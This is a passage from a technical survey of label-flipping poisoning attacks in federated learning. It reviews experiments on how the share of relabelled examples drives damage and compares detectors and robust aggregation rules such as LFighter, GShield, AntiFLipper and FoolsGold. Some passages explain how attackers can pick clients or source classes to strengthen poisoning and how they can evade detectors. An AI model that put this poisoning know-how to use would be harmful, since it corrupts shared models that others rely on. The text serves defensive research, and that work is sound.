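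If the attacker's clients are a random draw, each example has the same chance of belonging to a malicious client. The expected relabelled share therefore equals the malicious fraction, however uneven the data is. Unevenness does widen the spread around that average. An attacker with 10% of the clients never gets near one half of a class on even data, but sometimes will on uneven data. By the one-half rule, this wider spread helps an attacker with few clients and can hurt one that controls most of them. An attacker can also improve its odds by compromising clients with many source-class examples, or by choosing the source class after looking at the data it has.

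The formula assumes that the server weights clients by the size of their datasets. If the server takes a simple mean instead, as in the experiments of Tolpegin and colleagues, each $n_{k,s}$ has to be divided by the client's total number of examples. This correction is exact if clients take one step per round. For example, if a malicious client holds only 100 pictures, all of dogs, and an honest client holds 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are dogs, the relabelled share is one half with weighting. Under a simple mean, the effective share rises to about 91%, because dogs make up all of the malicious client's update but only a tenth of the honest one's.

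### Circles relabelled as donuts

Perifanis and Pavlidis tested an attack among clients whose data differed widely. They took a small image network pretrained on a large collection of photographs and trained it centrally on 40,000 drawings from Quick, Draw!, a set of sketches collected through an online game. It then recognised 97.5% of test drawings from ten classes. Ten clients continued the training, changing only the last layer. They held between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings each, from seven to ten classes, in proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with $\alpha = 0.35$. In each of the 50 rounds, all ten clients made one pass through their data.

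Malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. The researchers drew a new set of malicious clients for each malicious fraction, so the larger groups don't contain the smaller ones.

| Malicious clients | Their share of all training drawings | Circles relabelled | Relabelled share | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 31 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
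| 3 | 34.3% | 888 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 5 | 50.1% | 296 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 10 | 100% | 1,381 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

Three malicious clients with a third of the weight in the average did real damage because they held most of the circles, while five with half of the weight achieved nothing. Only one client belonged to both groups. Based on the counts, the other two in the smaller group together held at least 623 circles, or 45% of the total.

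The five clients might have succeeded with a different source class. They held 50.1% of all drawings but only 21.4% of the circles, so they held about 54% of the drawings in the other nine classes combined. That means they had more than half of the drawings in at least one of those classes.

With all ten clients malicious, no correctly labelled circles remained, and the attack success rate passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7. With three malicious clients, the rate rose much more slowly, reaching 11.8% after 40 rounds, and was still rising after 50. Under the one-half rule, however, a model with a relabelled share of 64.3% should eventually call every circle a donut. More rounds might have brought the rate closer to that prediction. The choice of drawings may also have kept the rate low, since the researchers gave clients the drawings that were hardest for the starting model. That model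 classified 90.3% of the clients' training drawings correctly, compared with 97.7% of the test drawings, so the relabelled circles were probably less typical than the test circles.

A backdoor attack on the same clients did succeed more often as the fraction of malicious clients grew, because the attacker could add its trigger to drawings of any class except donuts. Its success rate was 21.9% with three malicious clients, 31.3% with five and 54.7% with ten.

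These results support the view that the relabelled share predicts damage better than the malicious fraction does. They don't show where damage begins, since no run had a share between 21.4% and 64.3%, and each row comes from a single run with a fixed random seed. The test also favoured the defender to an unknown extent, because 403 of the 500 test circles had been in the central training set, and the model may have kept classifying those correctly for longer than it would new drawings.

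Nor does the share settle everything, since the damage in Bhatnagar and colleagues' tests also depended on how many clients held the false labels.

### Networks trained in full

A relabelled share of 21.4% had no effect in the sketch experiment, but Tolpegin and colleagues found that dog recall fell by 25.4 percentage points when 20% of clients were malicious. Their data was split evenly across clients, so the relabelled share was also about 20%. They trained the whole network from scratch, while the sketch model was mostly frozen and accurate from the start. The two experiments also used different classes and different numbers of clients per round.

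Client selection could account for some of the gap. All ten sketch clients took part in every round, which kept the relabelled share at 21.4%, whereas about 26% of Tolpegin and colleagues' rounds would include at least two malicious clients out of five. But attacks can do damage without client selection. In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, 20 clients with even shares of CIFAR-10 all took part in every round, and plain averaging still got steadily worse as the number of attackers increased.

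Evidence from Tolpegin and colleagues weakens the explanation that the accurate starting model made the difference. Their late-poisoning runs also attacked a network that had already learned much of the task, and a malicious client in the last round still lowered recall for the dog class.

Training a whole network from scratch doesn't guarantee damage either. In the paper where plain averaging deteriorated on CIFAR-10, it performed well on handwritten digits with some clients relabelling 7s as 1s, even though it has no defence. The digit classes are more distinct, and the network trained on them was much smaller, so it had less capacity to learn individual false labels.

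The most likely remaining explanations for the sketch model's resistance are its well-separated classes and its frozen layers. Before the attack, it misclassified only three of 500 circles as donuts. Its clients could adjust only a linear classifier on fixed features, and random label flips hardly affected this kind of model in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A direct test would let the same clients train more of the network on the same data. Perifanis and Pavlidis plan to do this, and to repeat their runs with several seeds and client populations.

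### Accuracy lost without an attack

Uneven data can lower accuracy even when every client is honest, as it did on Hsu and colleagues' most skewed splits of CIFAR-10. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of this loss to client updates that point in different directions. To measure how much an attack lowers accuracy on uneven data, one therefore needs a run on the same split without the attack.

*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which five of 20 clients relabelled handwritten 5s as 8s. In the uneven tests, a few favoured digits made up 80% or 90% of each client's data. Under attack, four robust aggregation rules reached 84% to 85% accuracy on even data, but only 65% to 72% at the 90% level. The researchers left plain averaging out of the uneven tests because it wasn't designed for such data. They report its accuracy only on even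 data with no attack, where it reached 84.5%.

Much of that drop can't be a direct effect of the false labels. Under the rule that takes the median of each parameter, recall fell from 60% to 2% on the 5s, from 79% to zero on the 8s, and from 93% to zero on the 9s. Nobody had relabelled any 8s or 9s, and relabelling 5s as 8s should make a model more likely to predict "8". The 5s account for at most about six of the 19.5 points of accuracy lost. Even their loss may be partly due to the uneven data, since recall on the 8s and 9s fell even further.

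*AntiFLipper* includes undefended runs in which 40% of clients swapped labels in pairs (0 with 1, 2 with 3 and so on) and all clients took part in every round. Under plain averaging, accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over all rounds, was 51.9% on even data and 54.0% on a Dirichlet split with $\alpha = 1$. A model that recognises the pair but guesses between its two digits would score about the same. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 47.2% and 51.0%, so mild unevenness didn't make the attack worse on either dataset.

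The paper has no run without an attack, but its defence excluded every malicious client within 18 rounds, so the defended runs give a rough baseline. In those runs, going from even to uneven data lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on digits and 1.9 on CIFAR-10. Without the defence, the attack lowered accuracy by 45 and 43 points on the two digit splits, and by 23 and 17 on the two CIFAR-10 splits. The baseline is imperfect because it includes the rounds before all the malicious clients were excluded, and afterwards the model learned from only 60% of the clients.

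The cleanest separation comes from *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, which varied both the Dirichlet parameter and the strength of the attack. One client in ten changed label $y$ to $9-y$ on a given percentage of its handwritten digits. The accuracies under plain averaging were:

| Dirichlet parameter | No attack | 60% flipped | 80% flipped | All flipped | Loss when all flipped (points) |
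|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.41% | 94.27% | 94.29% | 94.15% | 0.26 |
| 1 | 94.37% | 93.86% | 94.02% | 94.24% | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 94.07% | 93.72% | 92.78% | 83.27% | 10.80 |
| 0.05 | 94.68% | 94.18% | 92.01% | 85.73% | 8.95 |
| 0.03 | 94.26% | 93.74% | 91.59% | 83.12% | 11.14 |
| 0.01 | 94.56% | 93.56% | 88.27% | 85.05% | 9.51 |

Without an attack, uneven data barely reduced accuracy, so the losses in the last column are due to the false labels. A single malicious client did no noticeable harm at a parameter of 1 or more, but at 0.1 or less it lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points, about as much as misreading one digit every time. This is consistent with the relabelled share, because on very uneven data one client can hold most of the examples of a digit.

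The loss did not keep growing as the parameter fell from 0.1 to 0.01. Once the malicious client holds most of the examples of a digit, making the data more uneven gives it little more to relabel. What it holds also depends on the random draw.

The effect of partial flipping fits the one-half rule less well. If the malicious client held every example of a digit, flipping 60% of them should have been enough to change the model's answer, yet accuracy fell by at most one point. The client may have held only some of the digit's examples, or training may have stopped before the model converged. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

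Uneven data did no harm here partly because each client took only one local step per round. With many local steps, both the uneven data and the attack would probably reduce performance.

Clients did take many steps in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, making three passes through their data per round. The paper measures how much recall on the 7s varied during training, as the standard deviation over the rounds divided by the mean. Under plain averaging, the results were:

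| Malicious percentage | Even data | Dirichlet parameter 1 | One digit per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| 20% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 40% | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.36 | 1.25 |

Before any attack, recall was already more than twice as unstable with one digit per client as with even data. The percentages in that column presumably refer to the ten clients that held 7s, as only they had anything to flip. If so, 40% means four malicious clients out of 100, compared with 40 out of 100 with even data, but about the same share of 7s was relabelled. In both cases the attack made recall about 2.8 times as unstable.

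## Finding malicious clients by clustering updates

A server can compare its clients' updates even though it can't inspect their labels. Clients that relabel the same class push the same output neurons in the same direction, so their updates should resemble one another and differ from the honest ones. If the server finds this group, it can leave those updates out of the average. Source-class recall should then recover quickly, as it usually did in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments once the poisoning stopped. However, honest clients also form groups when they hold different classes.

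### Reducing each update to two numbers

Tolpegin and colleagues measured the attack and also proposed a detector. The server first chooses a class that an attacker might be relabelling. Over many rounds, it collects from each client's update only the parameters that feed this class's output neuron. It then standardises each parameter by subtracting its average over all the collected updates and dividing by its standard deviation, so that parameters with large values don't dominate.

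Each update is still a list with one number for every feature that the last layer receives, which is too many to plot. Principal component analysis (PCA) reduces the list to a few numbers while keeping as much of the variation between updates as possible. If the standardised updates are $u_1, \dots, u_m$, the first principal component is the direction $v$, a vector of length one, that maximises

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (v \cdot u_i)^2$$

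The first principal component is the direction along which the updates differ most. The second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. The server plots each update by its position along these two directions, and a person looks for two separate groups in the plot.

PCA has no information about which clients are malicious, so it reveals an attack only if the attack is a main source of variation. Suppose a share $f$ of the updates is malicious, and the average malicious update lies a distance $D$ from the average honest one. If both groups have variance $\sigma^2$ along the line between these averages, the variance of all the updates along that line is

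$$\sigma^2 + f(1-f)D^2$$

The attack adds $0.16D^2$ when 20% of updates are malicious but only about $0.02D^2$ when 2% are, so at 2% the two groups have to be almost three times as far apart to stand out equally well.

When data was spread evenly across clients, malicious updates were far enough from honest ones to form a visibly separate group. Tolpegin and colleagues found this in all eight of their plots, which covered CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST with 2%, 4%, 10% and 20% of clients malicious. Each plot pooled updates from about 190 rounds. With five clients per round, that makes roughly 950 points, of which only about 19 would come from the single malicious client in the 2% runs. The groups stayed separate even though the shared model changed a good deal over those rounds, which could have made them overlap.

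The researchers don't report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for these results. Their plots mark the malicious updates in a different colour, which a real server couldn't do, and the procedure ends with the plot, so a person has to decide where to separate the two groups. One plot covers every possible target for a given source class, but a server that doesn't know which class is under attack needs a plot for each class, or 100 plots in a 100-class task. The researchers suggest running the analysis in each round before averaging, but each round gave them only five updates, and they tested the method on updates pooled from many rounds. They tested it with at most 20% malicious clients, although they had measured the attack with up to 50%.

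### LFighter

Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues described an automatic detector in a 2022 preprint, *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, and published it in 2024 as LFighter. It needs neither a human reader nor a search through every class.

In each round, the server measures the length of every client's gradient at each output neuron and adds up the lengths for each neuron. It takes the two neurons with the largest totals as the likely source and target, because the conflict between honest and malicious clients keeps errors there large while errors at the other neurons shrink. It then joins each client's gradients at those two neurons into one vector and sorts the vectors into two clusters with k-means. This method starts with two centres, then repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearer centre and moves each centre to the average of its vectors until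 the clusters stop changing.

The server still has to decide which cluster is malicious. Attackers share an objective, so their gradients tend to be more alike than those of honest clients. For each client $i$ in a cluster $c$, the server finds the largest angle $\theta_{ij}$ between its vector and that of any other client $j$ in the cluster. It averages these angles and multiplies the result by the cluster's share of all $n$ clients:

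$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{|c|}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i\in c}\max_{j\in c}\theta_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in c}\max_{j\in c}\theta_{ij}$$

The server discards the cluster with the lower score and averages the remaining updates as usual. For example, if 12 honest clients have largest angles of 80 degrees on average and eight malicious clients have 30, the scores are 48 and 12. If 12 clients were malicious and eight honest, with the same average angles, the malicious cluster would score 18 and the honest one 32, so the server can detect a malicious majority if its updates are clustered tightly enough.

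Jebreel and colleagues instead assume that attackers make up at most half of the clients that hold the source class. This is weaker than what Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean require, which is the exact number of attackers, but the server still can't observe whether it holds. The assumption can fail when data is spread unevenly across clients, even if the attacker controls few of them.

The rule also discards a cluster in every round, whether or not anyone is attacking. *EnCAgg* (2026), a defence against model poisoning, criticises clustering defences in general because forced clustering may throw out honest updates when no malicious ones are present. In LFighter's own tests, discarding a cluster seems to have done little harm, at least to the stability of source-class recall. When clients hold similar data, the model can learn much the same thing from either cluster.

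### Results up to 50% attackers

The tests used handwritten digits with 100 clients, and CIFAR-10 and a set of film reviews with 20 clients each. For the film reviews, attackers relabelled positive reviews as negative. All clients took part in every round. The table shows how much source-class recall varied over the rounds, measured as its standard deviation divided by its mean, for plain averaging and for LFighter.

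| Data | Averaging, no attack | Averaging, 40% | Averaging, 50% | LFighter, no attack | LFighter, 40% | LFighter, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, even | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Digits, Dirichlet parameter 1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Digits, one per client | 0.27 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, even | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
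| CIFAR-10, Dirichlet parameter 1 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Film reviews, even | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

With up to 40% of clients attacking, recall under LFighter was about as stable as without an attack in five of the six settings. In the sixth, digit classification with mildly uneven data, recall became less stable with each increase in the number of attackers. With 10% of clients attacking in that setting, the variability in recall was 0.15 under LFighter and 0.12 under plain averaging, so recall was slightly less stable with the defence than without it.

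Jebreel and colleagues write that their method excluded all the attackers on CIFAR-10 data split evenly among clients, even when half of the clients were malicious. Yet recall was nearly twice as unstable as without an attack. Training on only half of the clients might explain part of the difference.

Accuracy, source-class recall and attack success rate, averaged over the last ten rounds, show a similar pattern. On evenly split digit data, most of the compared defences still worked when 40% of clients were attackers, but only LFighter and Multi-Krum did at 50%. The defences differed more on CIFAR-10, where false labels barely change the update as a whole. On the mildly uneven split, even the full output layer no longer clearly separated malicious from honest clients, while the two selected neurons did. Every defence except LFighter performed worse on this split.

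*AntiFLipper* provides a comparison by other researchers. Its malicious clients altered several labels, whereas LFighter was designed for attacks with one source class and one target class. With 40% of clients malicious, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Method | Even data | Dirichlet parameter 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Tolpegin's detector | 70.3% | 53.6% |
| LFighter | 70.0% | 64.6% |
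| AntiFLipper | 70.1% | 68.2% |

Tolpegin's detector matched the best methods on even data but beat plain averaging by less than three points on uneven data. LFighter scored 5.4 points lower on uneven data than on even data. On handwritten digits, both detectors reached about 97% on both splits, so an easy dataset can hide this weakness. They were also the two slowest methods on digits, taking 120 to 170 milliseconds to combine each round's updates, compared with about 5 milliseconds for plain averaging.

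### Why uneven data hides the attackers

The problem is clearest in the extreme case where each client holds a single class. Suppose a model distinguishes only 1s, 3s and 7s, and an attacker relabels 7s as 1s. By the softmax formula, the gradient at each output neuron is the predicted probability, minus 1 if the neuron is for the labelled class. The table gives the gradients at the neurons for 7 and 1. The untrained model gives each digit a probability of one third, and the trained model gives 0.8 to the correct digit and 0.1 to each of the others.

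| Client's data | Untrained model (7, 1) | Trained model (7, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 7s with correct labels | −0.67, +0.33 | −0.2, +0.1 |
| 1s with correct labels | +0.33, −0.67 | +0.1, −0.2 |
| 3s with correct labels | +0.33, +0.33 | +0.1, +0.1 |
| 7s labelled as 1s | +0.33, −0.67 | +0.8, −0.9 |

The three honest clients differ because they hold different digits. At the start of training, the malicious client's gradient is identical to that of the honest client with 1s, since both are training the model to answer "1". After training, the two gradients are still only about 15 degrees apart, although the malicious one is more than five times as long. The gradient of the honest client with 7s, whose data differ from the attacker's only in the label, is 158 degrees from the malicious client's. These figures leave out image features, which also affect the weight gradients and make real 7s and 1s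 easier to tell apart.

Jebreel and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment where each client held examples of only one digit, and four of the ten clients with 7s were malicious. When they plotted the gradients at the two neurons, each digit formed its own cluster, and the four malicious updates were next to those from the honest clients with 1s. A method that assumes one honest cluster and one malicious cluster doesn't fit such data.

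The server therefore uses a different procedure when each client holds one class. It picks the two most active neurons separately for each client and clusters the gradients with HDBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups of points and determines how many there are. It then identifies the most active neuron of each cluster. If two clusters share the same most active neuron, the smaller presumably contains the attackers, and the larger contains honest clients that hold the target class. The server discards the smaller cluster and any client that belongs to no cluster. In the tests with one digit per client, this produced no false positives.

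That result requires fewer attackers than honest clients with the target class. Ten clients held 7s and ten held 1s, so even when half of the holders of 7s were malicious, the honest holders of 1s outnumbered them two to one. If the attackers had outnumbered the honest holders of 1s, the server would have discarded the honest clients. The server may also exclude the only examples of a rare class, because an honest client that is the only one with that class may not join any cluster.

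The server also has to determine which procedure to use. Jebreel and colleagues suggest that it could look at a plot of the gradients, ask clients which classes they hold, or infer this from the signs of the bias gradients. They tested data spread evenly across clients, data split with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, and data with one class per client. Much real data probably lies between the last two, with clients holding a few classes in very different amounts, and they didn't test either procedure on such data.

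Li and colleagues tested PCA on data of this intermediate kind while developing Honest Score, their scheme for selecting clients. They trained on Fashion-MNIST with 20 clients, five of which relabelled T-shirts and trousers as bags, and plotted three principal components instead of two. With even data and no attack, all clients lay close together. When the attack began, the honest clients stayed together and the malicious ones moved well away. With uneven data, where a few favoured classes made up 90% of each client's examples, the honest clients were also far from one another, and the researchers concluded that they couldn't identify the attackers without further information.

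The 20 clients fell into four groups of five, each sharing the same favoured classes, and the attackers made up one whole group. They would have stood apart from the other 15 clients even if they had labelled everything correctly. The test covered only one proportion of malicious clients and produced plots without error rates, but it shows that a separate cluster isn't evidence of an attack when clients' data differs this much.

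### Learning the honest pattern first

One way around this is to measure how much honest clients differ before any attack begins. Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025) do this in *GShield* by splitting training into an opening phase, in which they assume no client is malicious, and a detection phase.

During the opening phase, the server compares the last-layer gradients of all participating clients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for gradients at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. It forms two clusters with k-means and keeps the larger, denser one, so that it also leaves out honest clients with unusual or poor data. It records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarities in that cluster and averages them over the opening rounds. From then on, it accepts client $i$ only if its similarity score $s_i$ satisfies

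$$\frac{|s_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \le z$$

where $z$ is a fixed limit. If honest scores followed a normal distribution with this mean and spread, a limit of two would wrongly reject about 5% of honest updates in each round. A more uneven federation has a larger $\sigma$, so the server automatically becomes more tolerant.

The experiments used 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. The table shows source-class recall after five attack-free rounds on CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, and on Fashion-MNIST. The researchers compared GShield with Krum, the trimmed mean, the median and FLAME, a defence that combines clustering with added noise. The table includes only the best of these four in each case.

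| Malicious fraction | Darknet, GShield | Darknet, best other | Fashion-MNIST, GShield | Fashion-MNIST, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79.5% | 36.2% | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 93.6% | 93.1% |
| 15% | 88.9% | 53.2% | 93.2% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 1.4% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 0.2% | 92.3% | 88.8% |

GShield helped a lot on the network traffic, but on the clothing pictures it helped very little until a quarter of the clients were malicious. The abstract's claim that it improves accuracy on the attacked class by 43% to 65% matches only one row of the results, Darknet with 5% malicious clients, and those gains are in percentage points.

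The Darknet figures are also erratic. The other defences did far better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, and the increase in attackers can't explain that improvement. On uneven data, the clients chosen as attackers in the 5% runs may have held more of the source class.

Sameera K. M. and colleagues report recall and F1 scores for the final model, but not how many honest clients GShield rejected. A larger concern is that some operators can't guarantee that training starts with only honest clients. A group of hospitals might do so by starting with members that have checked their labels, but the operator of an app that anyone can install could not. If attackers are present from the first round, the server may learn to treat their updates as normal.

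### How many honest clients get rejected

A detector that rejects honest clients can harm the model even when there is no attack. Clients with unusual data are most at risk of being rejected, and they may be the only ones whose updates can help the model learn a rare class.

*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening* (2026) reports both kinds of error for a method that keeps a running trust score for each client:

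| | Dirichlet parameter 0.5 | Dirichlet parameter 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates accepted | 4.2% | 11.5% |
| Honest updates rejected | 9.7% | 23.1% |

With the more uneven data, the server rejects almost a quarter of honest updates. If these rates held in a system where ten of 100 clients were malicious, the server would reject about nine malicious updates and 21 honest ones per round, so 70% of the rejected updates would be honest. With only one malicious client among the 100, 96% of the rejected updates would be honest. At the malicious fractions that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, nearly all of them would be.

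The trust scores separated honest clients from attackers much better than the individual rejections did. At a parameter of 0.5, honest clients settled near 0.48 and attackers fell to about 0.03, with no overlap between the two groups at the end of training. Even at 0.1, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic was 0.96, where 1 means no overlap. An honest client may look suspicious in one round because of the batches it drew or the state of the shared model, whereas an attacker with permanently false labels looks suspicious repeatedly. A server is therefore better off gathering several rounds of evidence before banning clients.

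*FedReason* (2026) uses a large language model to set each client's weight from statistics about the updates. In tests where three of ten clients were malicious and reversed the signs of their updates, it detected all three in the first round and excluded no honest client. Flipped labels were harder to detect, and its F1 score, which combines the share of attackers it excluded with the share of excluded clients that were attackers, fell from 1.00 to 0.85. In one of the two runs, it wrongly excluded an honest client in two rounds before correcting this. It identified the label flippers partly by testing individual clients' models on proxy data, so it needed more than the updates themselves. FLTrust, a method that compares updates with one the server trains on its own clean data, scored 0.89 but didn't detect the attackers until about round 32.

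A detection rate means little without the number of honest clients rejected. In the same experiment, Krum seemed to detect the attackers early, but it keeps only one client's update per round, so it also rejects six of the seven honest clients. The detector in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) identified about 95% of label flippers in one set of tests and nearly all of them in another, with 10% to 40% of clients malicious, but judging it also requires knowing how many honest clients it rejected.

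Several recent defences designed for other attacks try to limit false alarms directly. *FedSurrogate* (2026), a backdoor defence, is based on the observation that the group of suspects often contains honest clients when data is uneven. It checks the suspects again by the direction of their gradients, then replaces the updates that still look suspicious with surrogates at a reduced weight. If a flagged client is actually honest, this does less harm than excluding it. *EnCAgg* uses a few clients that the server already knows to be honest to identify which cluster to trust, which helps when attackers are so numerous in a round that they form the largest cluster.

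*SD CSFL* (Alharbi, 2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the false positive rate. The server scores a set of known clean examples, made from synthetic data, and sets its threshold so that only a chosen percentage of them exceed it. If honest clients' scores follow the same distribution, no more than about that percentage of honest clients will be flagged. The guarantee weakens if the distributions differ, and clients with very uneven data are the least likely to resemble the calibration set. Alharbi reports results for manipulated gradients and backdoors on CIFAR-10 and a set of bird photographs.

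An attacker who knows how a detector works can adapt to make it less effective, so error rates measured against a fixed label flip are probably too low.

### Accuracy as the signal

A server can also measure how well a model agrees with a client's labels, instead of clustering gradients. In *AntiFLipper*, each client tests the shared model on its own training data at the start of the round and reports the accuracy. A client with flipped labels should report low accuracy, because the shared model mostly predicts the correct labels, which don't match the flipped ones. The server compares each report with the average and adjusts the client's trust score in proportion to the square of the difference. It leaves out clients whose trust score falls below a threshold, and bans them after a set number of such rounds.

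In the experiments, the accuracy that malicious clients reported fell to nearly zero early in training on digits and within 20 rounds on CIFAR-10. The method also detected every attacker when the poisoning began halfway through training or was only occasional. Testing the model on 10% of each client's data worked equally well and increased the client's computation by about 1%.

However, the attack in those experiments made the signal unusually strong. An accuracy near zero means that almost all of a malicious client's labels disagreed with the shared model's answers. If a client's data were spread evenly across ten classes and it relabeled only one, it would report an accuracy at most about ten points below the others. Honest clients could differ by that much if some held mostly images of cats and dogs. The method also relies on each device to calculate and report its accuracy correctly.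 That assumption is reasonable if the attacker can change only its data, but not if it controls the training software.

*BRFID* proposes that the server test each client's model on validation data and look for a sharp drop in accuracy. In its intrusion-detection tests, the malicious client's model became less accurate with every increase in the share of labels it flipped, while the honest clients' models stayed stable. The experiment had only three clients, all of which reached an accuracy above 99.9% without an attack, so a poor model stood out far more than it would among clients with varied data.

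### Honest clients with wrong labels

All of these methods detect labels that disagree with the majority's, so they can't distinguish a malicious client from a mistaken one. If two clients train on the same images in the same random batches, and both have a third of their dogs labelled as cats, they send the same update whether the mislabelling was accidental or deliberate. Excluding either one has the same effect on the shared model. But exclusion matters to the honest client's owner, and banning a participant whose other labels are good also affects the model.

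Labeling mistakes and attacks are likely to occur together in malware detection, where users or automatic scanners label apps as harmful or harmless. In *Federated Learning for Robust Malware Detection under Noisy Labels and Malicious Sybils*, Augello, De Paola and Lo Re (2026) simulated 100 clients holding data on Android apps. Some had correct labels, some had random errors, and the malicious ones had inverted every label. The researchers compared the clients' updates by both distance and direction. Clients with random errors fell between the correctly labeled and malicious groups. Those with 10% to 20% of their labels wrong clustered with the correctly labeled clients, while those with most of their labels wrong often clustered with the attackers.

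Random labeling errors are probably easier to tell from an attack when there are many classes, because they affect all the output neurons, while flipping one class's labels to another affects mainly two. Systematic errors are probably harder to tell from an attack, because people tend to confuse the same similar classes, such as coats and shirts, that an attacker might choose.

Augello and colleagues also had to decide which group was honest. With two classes and every label inverted, the malicious clients form a consistent group, and in some simulations they were the majority. The researchers assumed that honest clients are more varied, much as LFighter does, but how this appeared in the data depended on the mix of clients. Honest clients had the higher cluster scores in about 71% of the experiments and the lower ones in the rest. The server therefore used the shape of the distribution of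 distances to decide whether high or low scores indicated honest clients. When the researchers replaced this choice with a fixed rule, performance dropped sharply at high levels of label noise.

The system lets suspected clients correct their labels. The server first retrains the shared model using only trusted clients. Each suspected client then measures the model's loss on its own examples and replaces the label with the model's prediction wherever the loss is especially high. Clients whose data has improved enough rejoin the training. In one simulation, 70% of clients were malicious and another 10% had errors in 60% of their labels, so 76% of all labels were wrong at the start. The corrections reduced this to below 10%.

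Correcting labels is better for honest clients than excluding them, since it keeps the data they labelled correctly. The result with 70% attackers is less convincing, because the corrections happen on the clients' own devices and the simulation assumes that malicious clients will help correct the labels they falsified.

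## Weighting clients by the direction of their updates

A detector that sorts clients into honest and malicious has to keep or discard each update whole. A server can instead keep all the updates and give suspicious ones less weight. Many methods of this kind judge an update by its direction, which determines where it pushes the shared model, and measure that direction with cosine similarity. For two updates $u$ and $v$,

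$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

where $\lVert u \rVert$ is the length of $u$. The result runs from 1 for updates that point the same way to −1 for opposite ones, and a client can't change it by sending a longer update. In the earlier dog example, the honest and flipped gradients were 154 degrees apart, which gives a cosine similarity of −0.90.

FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates point in similar directions to one another. FLTrust instead compares each client's update with one that the server computes itself, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction to the server's.

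### FoolsGold

Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold to defend against an attacker with many fake clients. These clients all push the model towards the same false answer, so their updates should be more alike than those of honest clients, whose data differs. The server doesn't need clean data or an estimate of the number of attackers, but it needs access to individual updates, and each class must appear in at least one honest client's data.

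In every round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far. Random batches make any single update noisy, and some of that noise cancels in the sum.
2. It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between the sums of every pair of clients, using only the output layer and giving more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's answers.
3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$.
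4. If $v_j$ is greater than $v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i / v_j$. Fung and colleagues call this pardoning. It helps an honest client that happens to resemble an attacker, because the attacker usually resembles its accomplices even more.
5. It sets $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$ and divides every $\alpha_i$ by the largest one, so that at least one client keeps full weight.
6. It replaces $\alpha_i$ with $\kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$, where $\kappa$ is a setting, and raises negative results to 0 and lowers those above 1 to 1.

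The server then multiplies each update by its $\alpha_i$ and adds the results to the model. This weight doesn't depend on dataset size, so a client can't increase it by duplicating its data.

Suppose two attackers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other, and an honest client has similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to them. Pardoning reduces the 0.3 to about 0.09. The honest client's $\alpha$ is then 0.91 and each attacker's is 0.05. Rescaling changes these values to 1 and 0.055, and the last step leaves the honest client at 1 and sets both attackers to 0.

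With $\kappa = 1$, the value used in the experiments, the last step gives zero weight to any client whose weight was below about 0.38 and full weight to any client above 0.62. This matters when there are many fake clients. If each of 990 fake clients kept a weight of 0.055, their combined weight would be about 54, while ten honest clients would have at most 10. Fung and colleagues ran an attack of this size on handwritten digits, with 990 fake clients relabelling 1s as 7s. FoolsGold stopped the attack, but the attack succeeded when they removed the last step.

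The researchers also compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, using ten honest clients that each held data for one digit and increasing the number of attackers from one to nine. FoolsGold still worked with nine attackers, while Multi-Krum failed once attackers exceeded about a third of all clients, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of attackers.

### Lone attackers and similar honest clients

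FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker. A lone label flipper has no accomplice sending similar updates, so it looks like any other client with unusual data and can keep its full weight. Fung and colleagues suggest running FoolsGold together with Multi-Krum, with Multi-Krum set to remove one client. In their test, this combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five at the same time, which neither method could do alone. But it again requires guessing the number of independent attackers.

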